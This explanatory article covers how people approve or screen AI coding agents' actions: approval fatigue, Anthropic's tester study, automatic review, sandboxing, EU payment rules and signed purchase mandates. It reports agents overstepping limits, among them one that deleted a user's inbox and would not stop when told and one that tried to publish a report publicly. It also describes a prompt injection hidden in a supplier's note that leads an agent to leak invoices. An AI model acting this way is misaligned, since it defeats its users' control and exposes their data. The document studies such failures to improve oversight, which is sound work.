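People who supervise AI agents have much the same task as the screeners and radiologists in those experiments, because they must spot a rare mistake among many correct actions. A coding agent, for example, writes and changes software by running commands on the user's computer. Most commands, such as listing the files in a folder, are harmless, but one might delete a company's database or publish its passwords. Developers therefore added approval prompts, which ask the user to allow one specific action before the agent takes it.

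Approval prompts require a person to approve each action they cover, but this requirement comes from product design rather than law. The developer decides which actions need a prompt, and the user can usually switch the prompts off.

### How a coding agent asks permission

When the AI model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposes a command, the surrounding software checks it against standing rules before running it. Some rules allow a kind of command, some block it and others require a prompt. If the rules do not settle the matter, the software pauses and shows the user the command. The user can approve it once, approve it and stop similar prompts, or refuse and explain what the agent should do instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original default was to ask before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

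A conversational instruction to an agent is much weaker than a pause that the software enforces. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, comes closest to setting a common rule. Under it, the program running the agent "MUST obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" (quoted in Ou, 2026, *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*). The protocol cannot enforce this, so each product asks for consent in its own way.

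*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial products, found that most approval prompts in use show only the raw command on a single line. A short command can start a long script, and the prompt doesn't show what the script will do.

### How users answer

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

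The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, and the same is true of the judges who approved 98% of warrants. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, users who refuse 30 of every 1,000 must be refusing most of them for some other reason, such as the agent going about the task in the wrong way.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users would catch.

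Many users had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. Researchers at OpenAI saw similar behaviour among their own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that frequent prompts can make agents less safe by driving users to settings with no restrictions. Like Peterffy's typing machine, these settings let work continue without a person at each step, but here the developers themselves provide them.

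Some of the damage is visible in bug reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect of the command clear. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review approval prompts carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often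 approve some type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many actions they approve.

Repeated approvals are also poor evidence of what a user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a product should not treat it as a stable preference. This matters because many products offer to turn one approval into a standing rule.

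### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people stop dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

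The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a second AI model that checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The results overlap as follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If both the classifier and the tester had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about one in 20 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

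The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Tiredness could explain the drop, as could the rarity of dangerous commands, since each tester had seen dozens of harmless ones by then. People who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

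The testers paid some attention to what they were approving. In real use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is better than chance but not good. The 5% refusal rate late in a session is little better than what random refusals would produce.

There are good reasons to doubt that developers at work would do as badly as the testers. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and deleting files in a test environment may not have seemed to matter. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours software built to recognise such commands. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped, so the study does not fully compare their judgement. Anthropic also sells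 Claude Code and benefits when customers let it work for longer. The company reports that business customers who adopted automatic review completed about 25% more code changes.

Even so, the 13.6% catch rate would have to be a very large underestimate for the prompt to work as a safeguard. If developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss 59%.

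### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model rated how serious any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm included deleting records from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

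This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. They may have kept manual prompts for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. The percentages also depend on how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones out of equal totals, the 6.3% would be about six harmful sessions and the 2.4% about seven, so automatic review would look slightly worse. Anthropic gives no totals that would rule this out.

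### Experiments in which people caught more

People did much better in Yan's study, which supports the idea that the low catch rate among Anthropic's testers came partly from their situation. Yan had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of these seven. They spent about 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action.

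Yan's participants had several advantages. More than a third of the actions went too far, so bad cases were common. The prompts explained each action in plain language, and the session ended long before anyone had seen 50 of them. Some actions were also mild. Of the 34 people who had to decide on each action individually, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome.

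A second group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it two times out of three. Yan had hoped that rules would settle decisions in advance, but most of these rules only postponed them. The comparison is not a perfect experiment, because Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment.

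Better prompts can improve people's judgement, though people take longer to decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four designs on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless because it names the right recipient and doesn't show what the file contains.

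| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The volunteers became slightly more cautious and also better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Their d′, which measures that ability, rose from about 1.3 with the first design to 1.8 with the last. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance.

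Half of these requests were unsafe, so the catch rates would probably be lower at work. Spending 33 seconds on each prompt would take 55 minutes a day for a developer who faced 100 of them.

### Automatic review becomes the default

Anthropic responded to its findings by replacing most prompts. In its auto mode, a second AI model checks each proposed action before it runs, allowing those it classifies as safe and blocking those it classifies as risky. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. If blocks continue, the ordinary prompts return.

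Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic, interactive coding sessions on every plan now usually start in auto mode, although organisations that use its configuration for American health privacy law still start with manual prompts. Users can also write a rule that forces a prompt for a particular action, even in auto mode.

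In one example the company gives from its own staff's work, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user for instructions.

In Anthropic's tests before the launch, automatic review also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Automatic review wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

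Anthropic gave that advice even though it had just reported a 13.6% catch rate for human review. The testers in its study saw a dangerous command without warning in the middle of routine work. But a developer about to change a live database knows that the next command matters, and may see only a few such prompts in a week. People may well do better in the developer's situation, though the study did not test it.

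In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them behave safely, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the classifier. He was more worried about hidden instructions in web pages and files that an agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from another company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and preferred to run agents where they could not reach anything valuable.

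An outside test in November gave a much less favourable result for a different kind of mistake, actions that go beyond the limits the user intended. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the automatic checkers of three coding agents. In its tasks, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read.

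When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of those 132 actions. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no actions outside them. Stating the limits in a sentence at the start of a task may therefore prevent more mistakes than an approval prompt for every step.

These results are consistent with the 89% in Anthropic's study. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous whoever types it, but whether deleting a colleague's file is wrong depends on what the user meant. The checker lacks that information, which is a reason to keep asking the user about some actions.

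### Practice at other developers

OpenAI relies more on limiting what its coding agent, Codex, can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and edit the project's files and run commands without asking. It needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the internet. These requests go to the user unless the user turns on automatic review. Calls to outside tools that carry a "destructive" label always need approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, if Codex operates other programs on the computer, the user still has to approve its access to each one.

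Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. The agents took 9,280 within the sandbox. Automatic review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agents found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. Trębacz and colleagues caution that automatic review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

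An AI agent's behavior can differ from what its settings indicate. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked them to approve every action that needed a permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. They found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on OpenAI's computers, and it opened Gmail without asking. Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it once created a draft email without a prompt because it had inferred permission from the request. Both companies have changed their products since then.

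### Payment approval in the European Union

AI agents increasingly make payments, and EU law already requires a human act for most electronic payments that a customer starts. Since September 2019, these payments have required strong customer authentication. The customer must prove their identity in two independent ways, using something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or a physical feature, such as a fingerprint.

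For an online payment, the bank must also tie the approval to a specific amount and recipient, and show both to the customer. If either changes, the approval is no longer valid. Someone buying a €60 train ticket might see the price and the railway's name on their phone and approve with a fingerprint. This prompt is far more informative than a raw computer command, and an agent cannot supply the fingerprint.

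The rules do not demand this every time. A bank may skip it in several cases:

- online payments of up to €30, until they add up to more than €100 or the customer has made five in a row
- repeated payments of the same amount to the same recipient, after the first one
- payments to recipients on a list that the customer has approved
- payments that the bank or card company judges to be low-risk, up to €500 if its fraud rate is low enough.

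Once a customer has authenticated an agreement with a merchant, the requirement does not apply to payments the merchant starts under it, such as a phone bill that varies each month.

An agent that spent €25 at a time could therefore make four purchases before the total reached €100. The limit on the low-risk exemption depends on the company's fraud rate. For card payments, a company may use the exemption up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, but up to €500 only if the rate is no higher than 0.01%. Few of the per-action rules for texting, insurance or court papers relax when the measured error rate falls.

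The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it, especially for cards. This is evidence that the human act helps keep thieves out, but not that customers think harder about what they buy. Fraudsters still persuade some people to approve payments to them.

### Purchases under a signed mandate

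An agent can't shop while its user is asleep if every purchase requires the user's fingerprint. Payment companies have therefore designed schemes in which the user approves limits in advance. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. It uses mandates, which are digital documents that the user signs cryptographically so that anyone can detect later changes.

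If the user is present, the agent fills a shopping basket and the user signs a mandate for those exact goods at that price, so the user still approves each purchase. If the user will be absent, they sign a mandate describing what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than €200 as soon as sales open. The agent then buys without asking again, and the merchant and the bank can check the purchase against the mandate. In March 2026, Mastercard introduced a related system, Verifiable Intent, which keeps a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. OpenAI's first shopping feature, launched with the payment company Stripe in September 2025, instead had the shopper confirm each order.

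A mandate that the user signs in advance replaces approval of each action with a limit that software can enforce while the user is absent. If the limit is €200, a payment system can reject every €201 ticket, but it cannot judge whether the user would like the seats. The signed mandate also makes it easier to settle who pays for a mistake, because it shows whether the agent exceeded its instructions or the user gave poor ones.

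It is less clear how such a mandate fits the EU rules. The customer must approve a specific amount and recipient, but a mandate to find the cheapest ticket may specify neither. The purchase might qualify for an exemption, or the merchant might start the payment under an earlier agreement, but that is difficult if the agent picks a shop the customer has never used.

American law has no general requirement that a person approve each action an AI agent takes. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions.

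### Proposed rules for agents

No government appears to have passed a general law requiring a person to approve each action of an AI agent. Laws about particular decisions still apply when an agent makes those decisions, so an insurer in California could not let an agent deny treatment as medically unnecessary.

Singapore has gone furthest in official guidance. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. The framework advises organisations to decide in advance which steps need human approval, and suggests requiring it for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight works.

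Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, covers the company's own models and ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to succeed is to work around the rules. This could make approval prompts more dependable, since a prompt is useless if the agent responds to a refusal by getting the same result another way. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

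### Which actions to put before a person

OpenAI's 10,000 actions show roughly how much work different rules create. The last column assumes 33 seconds per request, the median time with the most effective prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

| What a person approves | Requests | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 92 hours |
| Actions outside the sandbox | 720 | 6 hours 36 minutes |
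| Actions left after automatic screening | 3 | Under 2 minutes |

Approving every action makes most sense when an agent takes few actions and nobody can predict which will matter. The user may notice that an agent is about to delete a colleague's file even though no rule mentions colleagues. In Yan's study, the people who approved each action blocked at least as many excessive actions as either of the other groups. But reviewing 10,000 actions takes 92 hours, and users can't keep up with an agent that takes many actions a minute. All but a few will spend less time on each review or switch the prompts off, and the rule will then no longer protect them.

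A person who approves a plan makes one careful decision instead of hundreds of quick ones, and makes it before the agent has done any damage. Plans also often reveal misunderstandings, which are a common reason for people to intervene. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. But a plan cannot show what the agent will meet along the way, such as the hidden instructions in the supplier's note. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of only at the end, which suggests dividing long plans into stages.

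Limiting approval to actions that are irreversible or affect the outside world saves the user's time for decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. A user can undo a bad edit if the project keeps earlier versions, but cannot unsend an email. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations whose agents can freely read logs and edit files in the user's project, but need approval to submit a job to the computers or write elsewhere in the user's files. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

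The difficulty is sorting the actions correctly. Ou notes that deleting a file is reversible in a project that keeps old versions but permanent in storage that doesn't. Yan built software to classify tools by their consequences and simulated a rule that blocked one kind of action altogether. The software did not stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered.

Letting a second system screen actions first has the best measured results against obvious dangers, and the system checks the thousandth action as carefully as the first. It also leaves the user with so few requests that they could consider each one properly. If only three actions in 10,000 reach a person, that person can spend ten minutes on each. However, nobody looks at the actions the system wrongly approves, and the results from Yang and colleagues suggest that these could be common when the user has left something unsaid.

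A team can combine these methods by stating the task's limits at the start, approving the plan, screening routine steps automatically and prompting users only for a few actions, such as payments and changes to live systems. If prompts cover too many actions, users may dismiss them the way Citigroup's trader dismissed the pop-up warnings.

The team could also repeat Anthropic's test on its own staff to find out whether its remaining prompts work. If staff stopped 90 of 100 planted commands, the prompts would be worth the interruption, but if they stopped 14, the team would need another safeguard for those actions.
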